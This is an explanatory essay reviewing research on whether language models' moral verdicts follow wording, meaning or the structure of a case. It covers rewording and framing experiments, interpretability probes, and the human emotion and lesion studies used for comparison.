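*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) presents Delphi, a language model trained directly on moral judgments. Its developers started with a model they had trained on common-sense questions, then trained it further on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, mostly from educated white Americans. Delphi labelled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues,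 2025), reports that Delphi agreed with the human label on 92.8% of new examples, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. The comparison favours Delphi because the new examples came from the same collection as its training examples, and GPT-4 had no special training on that collection.

Delphi also learned something about combining features. Its developers trained one version only on simple acts, such as "speaking", and another on a mixture that included acts in context, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The second version scored 89.7% and the first 87.1%, although the second's training set was one-seventh the size.

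Delphi's mistakes often involved the same kind of combination. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* describes how Delphi excused ignoring a call from the boss during a meeting but struggled with unlawful acts, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that when visitors to Delphi's website asked about Christmas presents for one's children, the model called $15 reasonable, $15 million okay and $15 billion wasteful.

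The phrase "semantic matching" describes the Moral Choice Machine exactly and the moral direction fairly well, but both systems are now outdated. It's much less clear that the phrase describes a current chatbot.

### What a transformer adds

A transformer, the kind of network behind current chatbots, also compares vectors by dot product. For each token $i$, every layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then mixes information between tokens, a step called attention:

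$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $w_{ij}$ is the share of token $j$'s value that goes into the new vector for token $i$. In the sentence "Dana lied to the mugger", if "mugger" has a scaled dot product of 2 with "lied" and 0 with "Dana", and we ignore the other words, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The new vector for "mugger" then carries a lot of information about the lie, and later layers can treat it as representing a mugger somebody lied to.

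Attention in a transformer is a kind of matching, but it compares the words of one text with each other. The Moral Choice Machine, by contrast, compared a question with two fixed answers and took its verdict directly from the result. Attention only moves information between words. Each layer then passes the vectors through a nonlinear function, which lets the network respond to a combination of features and not just to their sum.

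Four cases show why that matters. You can tell the truth or lie, and you can be talking to your manager about the client's figures or to a mugger who wants to know where your friend is hiding. Most people would say that honesty is right with the manager and wrong with the mugger, and that lying is wrong with the manager and right with the mugger. Now try to produce these verdicts by adding one number for the act ($T$ for truth, $L$ for lie) to one for the listener ($M$ for manager, $G$ for mugger), where a positive total means "right":

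$$T + M > 0, \quad L + G > 0, \quad L + M < 0, \quad T + G < 0$$

Adding the first two inequalities gives $T + L + M + G > 0$, and adding the last two gives $T + L + M + G < 0$, so no choice of numbers satisfies all four. A score that adds up the associations of single words must therefore get at least one of the four cases wrong, but a network with nonlinear layers can get all four right.

Two further things can make a chatbot's verdict differ from the most similar text in its training data. Training as an assistant changes which replies the model gives. A model that writes out its reasoning also adds each step to its input, so if it has written that the mugger has no right to know, it predicts its verdict partly from that sentence. Ye and colleagues note that asking models to reason step by step can improve their performance on reasoning tasks.

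The fact that a transformer compares vectors and predicts tokens doesn't show that it only matches. Correct answers don't show that it reasons either, since simple associations also produce them in most everyday cases. Written reasoning isn't conclusive, because a model could reach a verdict first and then write reasons to fit it, much as Haidt thinks people do.

### Three hypotheses and their predictions

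The architecture leaves at least three possibilities open. One is the textual matching hypothesis, which holds that a model treats two cases alike because they share words or word sequences. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They reason that machine-learning systems can be expected to handle new inputs that resemble their training data. Since language models receive all their input as sequences of tokens, they should generalise to similar sequences rather than similar meanings. Schröder and colleagues accept that assistant training makes the replies look more appropriate, but think this limit remains. They tested their prediction by rewording moral scenarios. The argument is weak where it infers the kind of similarity that matters from the form of the input, because texts that share no words can still have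 similar embeddings.

A model decides by semantic matching when it treats two cases alike because their learned representations of meaning are close, as the Moral Choice Machine did. In structured evaluation, by contrast, the verdict depends on who did what to whom and why, as in the moral grammar account of human judgment.

To see where the hypotheses disagree, suppose a model judges that Dana did wrong when she "lied to the manager to protect her friend", and consider three changes to the case:

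- A small edit replaces "manager" with "mugger".
- A paraphrase has Dana telling her boss something untrue so that a colleague will stay out of trouble.
- A new combination has the manager testing a fraud check. He asks his staff to try lying to him about the figures, and Dana does. Lies, managers and fraud often occur together in stories about wrongdoing, but here the person who hears the lie has asked for it.

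| Change | Textual matching | Semantic matching | Structured evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small edit | Still "wrong", because nearly all the words are the same | Changes only if the edit moves the representation far enough | Changes, because Dana is now deceiving an attacker |
| Paraphrase | May change, because the two versions share few words | Still "wrong" | Still "wrong" |
| New combination | "Wrong", because the familiar words are there | Probably "wrong", because the closest familiar cases are ordinary deceit at work | Changes, because the manager agreed to the lie |

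A model that gives the same verdict on many paraphrases is doing more than matching text, but it could be either matching meanings or evaluating the structure of the case. Small edits are a weaker test of which it is doing than they seem. People write about muggers and managers in very different ways, so even a simple embedding may place two sentences far apart when they differ only in that word. BERT's moral direction got most of its edited pairs right using only a dot product.

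The best way to distinguish semantic matching from structured evaluation is to test a model on combinations it did not see in training. Ye and colleagues warn that a model may simply reproduce what it memorised if it saw a test item during training. A single wrong answer is also weak evidence of semantic matching, because someone who evaluates the structure of a case can still misread it or weigh it badly. Researchers therefore need many cases, and they need to know how people answer the same ones.

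The boundary between semantic matching and structured evaluation is also less sharp than the table suggests. A representation could record separately who acted, who was deceived, who consented and who was harmed. If the verdict depended on those entries, comparing cases by their closeness in this representation would amount to structured evaluation. In practice, we need to find out how much of this structure a model represents and whether its verdicts depend on it. The answer may differ between models, and between familiar and unfamiliar cases in the same model.

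### What researchers find inside models

Interpretability researchers try to answer that question by studying a network's internal activity. One common tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a feature, such as a concern with loyalty, from the activity in one layer. The probe also gives a direction along which that activity differs most clearly between texts with and without the feature.

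Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes for six moral foundations, the original five plus liberty, on small open models. The training material paired each moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. The cosines between the six probe directions would be close to 1 if the models had only a general signal for moral content, and close to 0 if they represented the foundations as unrelated. The average in the main model was about 0.26, against 0.013 for six non-moral concepts such as tense and topic. So the model distinguishes the foundations but also represents something they have in common. This could be morality, but the study did not rule out emotional charge.

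The pattern appeared early in pre-training, without anyone labelling texts by foundation. Care and sanctity often went together, and the pattern did not reproduce the usual grouping in Moral Foundations Theory, which puts care, fairness and liberty on one side and loyalty, authority and sanctity on the other. With only six foundations, however, the statistical test could not have confirmed the usual grouping in any case.

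Reblitz-Richardson also looked at dilemmas in which two foundations conflict, such as when a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. The directions for the two foundations accounted for about 12% of the direction for the dilemma, compared with 4% for foundations not involved. Reblitz-Richardson thinks much of the remainder represents the conflict itself, but acknowledges that it may partly reflect the difference between short statements and stories. Word choice may also explain some of the probes' success, since they worked well from the earliest layer, where the model has done little to combine words.

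A probe shows that information is present, not that the model uses it. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, went further by changing the activity and observing the effect. They studied 14 models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. For each foundation, they took the average activity on scenarios that violate it and subtracted the average on contrasting scenarios, which gave a direction $v$. They then added a multiple of it to the model's activity $h$ while the model answered a moral questionnaire, the MFQ-2:

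$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ should raise the score for that foundation and a negative one should lower it. Scores changed this way, almost linearly, in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, so the directions affect the models' answers. The directions were also present before assistant training, which strengthened some and weakened others. Training made care more distinct in one Llama model and made all five foundations less distinct in one Qwen model.

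Yu and colleagues conclude that the models are not merely mimicking moral language. Their results count against pure textual matching, but semantic matching predicts them as well as structured evaluation does, because a semantic matcher would use directions in a space of meanings. The questionnaire also measures general concerns, and in people such scores only weakly predict verdicts on particular acts. The separate directions seem to be weaker support for several moral foundations over Gray's single template of harm than Yu and colleagues claim, because they built the directions from scenarios that people had already sorted by foundation.

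*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* lists the neurons that were most active on 54 moral prompts, with short descriptions by another AI system of what each neuron responds to. Only about 5% of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics. The highest-ranked of these was typically third on trolley problems and ninth on the other dilemmas and the role-playing prompts. Some of the other highly ranked neurons responded to the setting, such as the mechanism for diverting the trolley.

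This might mean that incidental wording influences the verdict, which the study calls the vocabulary trap. But a model reasoning properly about the situation would also need to represent the lever. The researchers didn't alter any neurons, so their data can't show which explanation is correct. A small share of ethics-related neurons could also still have a large effect.

A more direct test would target the roles in a case. "Dana deceived the manager" and "The manager deceived Dana" contain the same words and raise the same moral concern, but they put the blame on different people. If researchers found where a model represents who deceived whom, they could swap the roles there without changing the text. Under structured evaluation, the model should then blame the other person.

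## Do model verdicts follow the wording of a case or its meaning?

In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues report that moral ratings by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, correlated with average human ratings at 0.95 across 464 scenarios, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The scenarios came from five published studies and included yelling at a server, stealing a parking space and saving someone from an oncoming car. The researchers gave the model 16 example scenarios and then had it rate the rest from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral). In one of the five sets, they could also compare the model's ratings with those of different genders and age groups, and the correlation stayed above 0.93.

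The researchers called the finding "just one anecdote", but suggested a reason for it. Moral judgments depend heavily on whether somebody acted intentionally, caused damage and hurt a vulnerable victim, and these features may be easy for a model to detect. (Kurt Gray, one of the researchers, has a theory of moral judgment that centres on the same features.) If they are right, GPT-3.5 was performing a simple kind of structured evaluation. The misses they describe fit this explanation, because these cases involve conflicts between two concerns. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not. The model also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

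Another explanation is that GPT-3.5 was trained on these scenarios, or many like them. The researchers checked whether the model had memorised the items. But even if its training data didn't include a particular sentence about a man whipping his pony, it included many in which people condemn whipping animals.

### How a high correlation can hide large errors

The correlation between human ratings $x$ and model ratings $y$ is

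$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

where $i$ runs over the scenarios and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages. The formula subtracts each side's average and divides by each side's spread. If a model added a point to every rating, or doubled every rating, $r$ would stay the same.

Here are invented ratings of five acts, from people, a model, and a crude program that gives every good act 4 and every bad act −4.

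| Act | People | Model | Crude program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning a lost wallet | 3.0 | 4 | 4 |
| Holding a door for a stranger | 1.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Jumping a queue | −1.0 | −3 | −4 |
| Lying to a manager to protect a friend | −2.0 | −3 | −4 |
| Stealing from a colleague | −3.0 | −4 | −4 |

The model's ratings correlate with the human ones at 0.97 but differ from them by 1.3 points on average. The model rates jumping a queue and lying to the manager as equally bad, while people rate the lie as twice as bad. Even the crude program, which uses only whether each act is good or bad, reaches a correlation of 0.93. When a set of scenarios contains many clearly good and clearly bad acts, most of the correlation comes from separating the good acts from the bad ones.

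Real models make errors of this kind. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes research led by Matthew Grizzard, in which 940 people rated 60 situations. Grizzard's team compared the average ratings with predictions from GPT-4o and from text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3.5 in the 2023 study. The correlations were high again, but the predictions clearly differed from the human ratings in 52 situations. The models rated good and neutral acts higher than people did and bad acts lower.

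The models also reused the same few scores. One model gave only nine different scores to the 60 situations and the other gave 16, while the human ratings had 57 different values. Some of this difference is expected, because an average over hundreds of people can land almost anywhere on the scale, while a single answer tends to be a round number. Still, the models gave identical scores to situations that people thought were very different.

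### The rewording experiment

Schröder and colleagues tested whether people and models would still agree after a small change in the text. For 30 of the 464 scenarios, they wrote a second version that kept most of the words but changed the meaning. In one, they changed a single letter, so that a man who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him".

They randomly assigned 374 people in the United States to rate either the originals or the reworded versions, again from −4 to 4. The instructions warned that some of the behaviour might seem bizarre and that this was not a mistake. Four models received the same instructions and rated both versions ten times. They were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama-3.1 70b, and Centaur, a copy of that Llama model further trained on about ten million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur's developers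 had presented it as able to simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words, so it should have had the best chance of reacting as people do.

The table shows average ratings for six of the 30 pairs, with the original first and the reworded version second.

| Scenario and edit | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.9 → −3.82 |
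| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Finding an expensive briefcase and looking for its owner → its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Closing the elevator door on an elderly neighbour → an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Helping a man in a wheelchair across → into a busy intersection | 3.32 → 1.76 | 3.76 → 3.6 |

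Over all 30 pairs, the human average crossed from one side of zero to the other eight times. GPT-4o-mini's never did.

The next table gives the overall results. "Stability" is the correlation between a rater's ratings of the original and reworded scenarios, so a high value means the edits had little effect on the scenarios' relative ratings. "Shift" is the average number of points by which a rating changed. The last two columns give the correlation between each model's ratings and human ratings of the same version.

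| | Stability | Shift | Match with people, originals | Match with people, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.54 | 2.20 | | |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1 70b | 0.80 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the reworded scenarios correlate with human ratings at only 0.53. Human ratings of the original scenarios correlate with human ratings of the reworded ones at 0.54, so GPT-4o-mini predicts what people will think of a reworded scenario no better than other people's ratings of the original do. Llama and Centaur did slightly better, and their ratings were so similar that Centaur's extra training seems to have made almost no difference on this task.

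Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models were matching text.

### Does the experiment support that conclusion?

Part of the result is secure. Agreement with people fell significantly for all four models, even after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests they ran. They also fitted lines predicting each reworded scenario's rating from the original's. For Llama and Centaur, separate lines for people and the model fitted better than a shared one, so the edits affected people and these two models differently.

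The evidence that models ignored the edits is weaker for Llama and Centaur. Their stability (0.80 and 0.83) was higher than that of humans (0.54), but with only 30 scenarios and the same adjustment, chance could explain the differences (p = 0.28 and p = 0.12). Their ratings also moved by more than a point on average, which would be unlikely if they depended only on shared words. GPT-4o-mini also responded to some edits. It rated killing rats 2.4 points less harshly than killing stray cats, though still as wrong.

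The near-perfect match on the original scenarios also shows only that the models could tell good acts from bad ones. No original scenario had an average human rating between −1.96 and 2.4, so every act was clearly good or clearly bad. A program like the crude one above would correlate with these ratings at 0.99. Only the reworded scenarios included acts that people rated near the middle or disagreed about, which could be another reason the models did worse on them.

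The human ratings also call for some caution. Helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection still got an average rating of 1.76 from people. Perhaps some missed the changed word, as the models seem to have done, while others assumed the helper meant well. People disagreed a lot on this item, with a standard deviation of 2.67, compared with 1.01 on the original. Driving "a second" out of one's way to pick up a friend scored 3.01, hardly less than driving an hour.

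The task also differed slightly between models and people, because the models' prompt included example scenarios with ratings, as in the 2023 study, and people rated the scenarios without them. The examples may have encouraged a model to treat each new item as another ordinary scenario of the same kind, though nobody has measured this. All four models were already small or old when Schröder and colleagues released these results in August 2025, and they are far behind the models of late 2026.

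Textual and semantic matching would be hard to tell apart even in a perfect version of this experiment, because the sentences about shaming and shaving the elder share both a subject and most of their words.

### A repeat with clearer scenarios

Gray's group responded with a larger test. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the reworded scenarios made too little sense for anyone to judge. One described a person who "rescued a tree from an injured kitten". They took 72 scenarios from the 2023 study and wrote a new version of each, changing how much help or harm someone caused, how vulnerable the other party was, or whether the act was intentional. The human ratings of these 144 scenarios came from a representative sample of 727 Americans. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen-3-32B, an open Chinese model.

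The models' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.89 to 0.95 on the new versions and 0.97 to 0.98 on the originals. The average error was only 0.08 points larger on the new versions, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o-mini was among these models, so its lack of response to the beard and the briefcase can't simply mean that it fails to detect any change of meaning.

The researchers also asked people how confusing they found the scenarios. The reworded scenarios that Schröder and colleagues wrote averaged 2.70 for confusion, while every other group scored between 1.44 and 1.58. People also disagreed more about how moral the acts in them were. On these items, the models' errors were 1.08 points larger for the reworded versions than for the originals. Controlling for confusion reduced the gap to 0.63 points, which was still statistically significant. Controlling for disagreement as well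 reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer significant.

This reply accounts for only part of the original result. With 30 pairs, a gap of 0.44 points could be chance, but the data are also compatible with a gap of a whole point. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that allowing for human disagreement may remove too much, because people disagree about hard cases as well as badly written ones. Some of the items that GPT-4o-mini got most wrong are also easy to understand, such as a campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners and a parent who pays off debts before buying food for the children. GPT-4o-mini rated both about 3.8, while people rated them −1.35 and −0.32.

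The high correlations on the new scenarios need the same caution as the 2023 correlation, since a set with many clearly good and clearly bad acts produces them easily. A better measure would compare how far each model's rating moved between the two versions with how far the human rating moved. The errors suggest that the ratings themselves are still somewhat off. GPT-5's squared errors averaged 1.00, so it typically missed by about a point, while two random halves of the human sample differed by only 0.23 points on average. But GPT-5 did not consistently rate acts too high or too low.

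GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and appears to be the newest model in any published version of the rewording test.

### Changing the words and keeping the facts

The opposite test is to reword a case without changing what happened. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) cites earlier work in which models gave different judgments of paraphrases with the same meaning, but itself studies changes of circumstance that also alter human verdicts.

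van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, ran the largest test of this kind. They collected 2,939 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly, and had another model rewrite each one in several ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then decided who was at fault: the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. The models could also decline to give a verdict.

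Some of the rewrites were trivial, such as changing the weather or removing one sentence. After these edits, 7.5% of verdicts changed. Verdicts also changed in about 4% to 13% of cases when the models judged the same text again, so the trivial edits had no clear effect.

Changing the point of view had a much larger effect. One version kept the first-person narrator but dropped the forum's slang and ended with "Am I at fault?" In another, an outside narrator described what "the main person" did. Verdicts changed in 21.3% of cases for the first-person version and 27.3% for the third-person one. The models blamed a single side less often and more often decided that everyone or no one was at fault.

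Whether this counts as a failure depends on what people would do, and the study has no human comparison group. A human judge might reasonably trust a neutral report more than a story told by someone who wants to be found innocent. The researchers suggest that the models use the point of view as a clue to the social situation. But the forum's style may also steer a model towards the replies that usually follow such posts, which tend to take the poster's side. That would be a kind of matching to a genre rather than to particular words.

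One of their examples shows how a single sentence can change a verdict. A man tries to talk his girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious, and she feels judged. Three of the four models found nobody at fault when he ended his account by asking whether he had behaved badly, but three blamed him when he ended it with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead. The events are the same in both versions, but the man seems less willing to listen in the second, and a human reader might hold that against him too.

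Verdicts changed most often in close cases like this one. Across all the rewrites, verdicts that no one was at fault changed 54% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts against the other party. The more a model's verdicts varied when it judged the same text repeatedly, the more likely a rewrite was to change its verdict.

### Changing the question

Model verdicts also depend on how a researcher asks for them. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva normally asked for a verdict followed by an explanation. When they asked for the explanation first, 22.8% of verdicts changed, even though the text of the dilemmas was identical. When they moved the instructions, word for word, into the system message, where developers usually put general instructions for a model, 22.5% changed. This move changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, the most of any model, and 11% of Claude's, the least.

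The verdicts changed most when the models received only the dilemma, with no instructions. Another model sorted their free-form replies into the same categories, and 55% of the verdicts differed from the original ones. The replies mostly offered support and practical advice, and the share that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Somebody who tells a chatbot about a quarrel may therefore get a much gentler answer than benchmark results would suggest.

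These percentages probably overstate the effect somewhat. When two people sorted a sample of the free-form replies by hand, they agreed 89% of the time on whether the reply blamed the narrator at all but only 66% of the time on the exact category, so some of the apparent changes are disagreements about sorting. The researchers also chose the sample for these tests so that the four kinds of blame were equally common. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts went against the other party, and those are the most stable. We therefore can't directly compare the effect of changing the question with the effect of rewriting the story.

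Question format has also affected how well models seem to reflect human disagreement. Russo and colleagues asked the same question many times. Dillion and colleagues found that this method usually gave a poorer picture of the range of human answers than asking a model once to estimate what share of people would choose each rating, or the average and spread of their ratings. GPT-5 did especially well when it estimated the shares. So a model that nearly always gives the same verdict may still contain usable information about how divided people are.

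The wording of a yes-or-no question can bias a model's answer. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes experiments, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, in which models answered "no" to moral questions more often than "yes", even when the situations were logically identical. Suppose you ask a model whether Dana should tell the manager the truth, and then whether she should keep it from him. If it answers "no" both times, at least one answer is due to how the question was worded.

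### Does thinking first make verdicts steadier?

Many newer models have a thinking mode that produces intermediate reasoning before the answer. If wording affects verdicts mainly because models answer too hastily, thinking mode should reduce the effect. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared the instant and thinking modes of five models current in spring 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model had the same parameters in both modes, so differences in training could not explain a change in its answers. Each model answered 100 scenarios three times in each mode.

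Ten of the scenarios came in two wordings with the same meaning. Every model gave the same yes-or-no verdict on at least nine of the ten pairs, in both instant and thinking modes. That is encouraging, but with only ten pairs, the true rate for any one model could be about 20 percentage points lower. Thinking didn't improve consistency. Claude and DeepSeek were consistent on all ten pairs in instant mode and on nine in thinking mode.

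Across all the scenarios, switching on thinking changed 1% of verdicts for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen. The models changed the ethical theory they cited more often, in 9% to 19% of scenarios. Thinking may have made verdicts less dependent on a person's background. Ten scenarios came in three versions that differed in details such as a person's nationality, religion or age. DeepSeek's verdict varied among the versions for three of these scenarios in instant mode and for one in thinking mode.

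On the 21 scenarios where the five models disagreed, thinking brought them slightly closer together. An average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed in instant mode, and 6.7 agreed in thinking mode. This increase is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests Madur ran. The average amount of thinking ranged from 33 tokens per answer for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen, and Gemini's "instant" setting reduced thinking to a minimum rather than turning it off. The effect might be larger if Claude had more room to think.

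The older reasoning models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested were no more consistent when the question format changed. Four of them, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, changed 19.4% of their verdicts between formats. Three of these models show their reasoning, and the researchers looked for places where the models checked or reconsidered a conclusion. Models were less consistent when they reconsidered, probably because they did so mostly on the hard cases. When a model reconsidered a scenario under all three formats, its verdicts agreed across the formats 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it didn't reconsider under any of them.

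### Which hypothesis survives?

Strict textual matching now looks unlikely, at least for models from GPT-5 onwards. When coherent rewordings changed the harm or the intention, models closely followed human ratings. They also kept about three-quarters of their verdicts when the whole story was retold from a different point of view, and nearly all of them in the small paraphrase test. GPT-4o-mini's reaction to the beard and the briefcase is the best remaining evidence for textual matching, but semantic matching can also explain it.

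It is harder to choose between semantic matching and structured evaluation. Verdicts changed with the question format even though the facts of the case didn't, which counts against any simple version of structured evaluation. But a person who has worked out what happened can also hesitate between "everyone is at fault" and "no one is", and the format of the question might affect which they choose. The strongest evidence against structured evaluation is a verdict that changes with the format on an easy case, and those changes were less common.

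The strange scenarios that Gray's group objected to put familiar words into unfamiliar combinations. Closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito, for example, is worded like many unkind acts. A model that relies on the closest familiar case will condemn it, while one that evaluates the case's structure will take into account that the one left outside is a mosquito. Despite the confusion, people's average rating rose from −2.36 to 1.22, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed. The model's result looks more like matching than structured evaluation, though it comes from one small model from 2024.

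A better test would use scenarios strange enough to be new but clear enough that people agree about them. GPT-5 could help choose these scenarios, since its estimates of how confusing people would find each one correlated at 0.81 with people's actual ratings.

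## Does emotion shape model verdicts as it shapes human ones?

A model could follow the meaning of a case closely and still judge it differently from people, because people also have feelings about it. Haidt's and Greene's theories both hold that those feelings help produce the verdict, but this is hard to confirm. Suppose you hear that Dana lied to her manager, and you feel irritated and think she did wrong. The irritation may have led to the verdict or resulted from it. Brain scans don't resolve this, because they can show that emotional areas are active while people judge, but not whether that activity affects the verdict. Researchers need to study people who lack the emotional response, or induce an emotion and see whether verdicts change.

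### Patients with blunted emotions

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes, helps generate emotional responses. People with damage there usually keep their intelligence and knowledge of moral rules, but feel much less compassion, shame and guilt. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) gave 50 hypothetical scenarios to six such patients, twelve healthy people and twelve patients whose brain damage had spared the areas important for emotion. Each scenario ended with a question about whether the participant would take a particular action to achieve a particular result.

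The six patients answered normally when the question wasn't a moral one, and also when the harm was indirect, as when someone diverts a runaway boxcar towards one person to save five. They differed from the comparison groups only on some of the 21 scenarios in which the participant would harm someone directly. In eight of these, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, all six patients refused, as did nearly everyone in the comparison groups. In the other 13, a horrifying act would save several people, as when you smother your own baby to save a group. A larger share of the patients than of the comparison groups approved of the act in every one of these.

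Over those 13 scenarios, the patients' odds of approving were 4.7 times those of healthy people. For example, if 40% of healthy people approved of an act, about 76% of the patients would. With only six patients, the estimate is rough, and the difference only just reached statistical significance.

Koenigs and colleagues suggest that patients who feel little horror at an act fall back on the rules they know, including one against harming others and one in favour of saving as many people as possible. Abandoning a baby for convenience breaks both rules, so the patients refuse like everyone else. When the rules conflict, the patients lack the feeling that usually stops people from doing the harm.

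Other research supports this. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* describes a study that measured how much people sweated while considering such dilemmas. Healthy people with stronger responses were less willing to endorse harm, while patients with ventromedial damage showed no such response before endorsing it. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, by contrast showed more emotional arousal than healthy people and approved of sacrificing someone less often.

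However, the damage does more than remove emotion. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Patients with ventromedial damage refuse unfair offers more often than other people, apparently out of anger. *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that a simple change in emotional responsiveness can't explain both results. Koenigs and colleagues' own explanation is that the damage dulls patients' concern for others but also makes it harder for them to control frustration when treated badly. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of lesion studies, reports that the patients also tend to judge acts by their outcomes and neglect intentions. Some of their unusual verdicts may therefore come from a poorer grasp of the case rather than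 missing feelings.

These patients are about as close as psychologists can get to people who judge with less emotion, and most of their verdicts are ordinary. A language model that knew the moral rules but had no emotion could therefore agree with people about most cases, so we could learn almost nothing from its agreement about whether anything in it worked like a feeling.

### Can an unrelated feeling change a verdict?

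The irritation you feel at Dana's lie is an integral emotion, meaning that the case itself causes it. If the canteen smells of rotten food while you hear the story, your disgust is an incidental emotion, because it has nothing to do with Dana. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a paper on how people respond to moral dilemmas, draws this distinction. Incidental emotions are useful in experiments because a researcher can assign them at random.

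Most of these experiments use disgust, although *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality* reports that anger is more strongly related to people's moral ratings. But anger usually includes the thought that someone has done wrong, so making people angry may already push them towards a verdict. Dirt and decay can cause disgust without any such thought.

In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments and found that disgust made moral judgments harsher by 0.11 standard deviations on average. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen disgusted person would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen control about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The published results also showed signs that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished. After Landy and Goodwin corrected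 for this, the estimate was −0.01.

Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025), in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, found a much larger effect of 0.40 across 101 studies. But 49 of those studies were correlational, and many measured how easily people feel disgust in general. People who are easily disgusted do judge more harshly. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, found a correlation of 0.23 across 72,443 people, but this doesn't show that disgust causes the harsher judgments. Salvo and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.30 for disgust felt at the time of judging. They included only published work, which may partly explain why their figure is higher than Landy and Goodwin's, although their tests found no clear publication bias. In the eight studies most like the canteen, where the disgust had no particular target and participants judged someone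 else, the effect was −0.03.

Individual experiments give just as little support to the idea that disgust makes moral judgments harsher. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016) had people judge offences while holding one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or water at room temperature. The people with a hand in ice water judged most harshly, so discomfort mattered more than disgust. In *Moral judgment modulation by disgust is bi-directionally moderated by individual sensitivity*, subliminal disgust cues made 51 people slightly more accepting of the harmful acts in moral dilemmas. The researchers had expected the opposite, but they got the same result when they repeated the experiment with new participants.

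There is therefore fairly good evidence that feelings the act itself arouses cause moral verdicts, at least in hard dilemmas about harming someone directly, but only weak evidence that unrelated feelings do. The weak disgust results don't refute Haidt, because the quick disapproval in his model is a reaction to the act, and no one has found a way to randomly assign who feels it.

### Adding a feeling to the case

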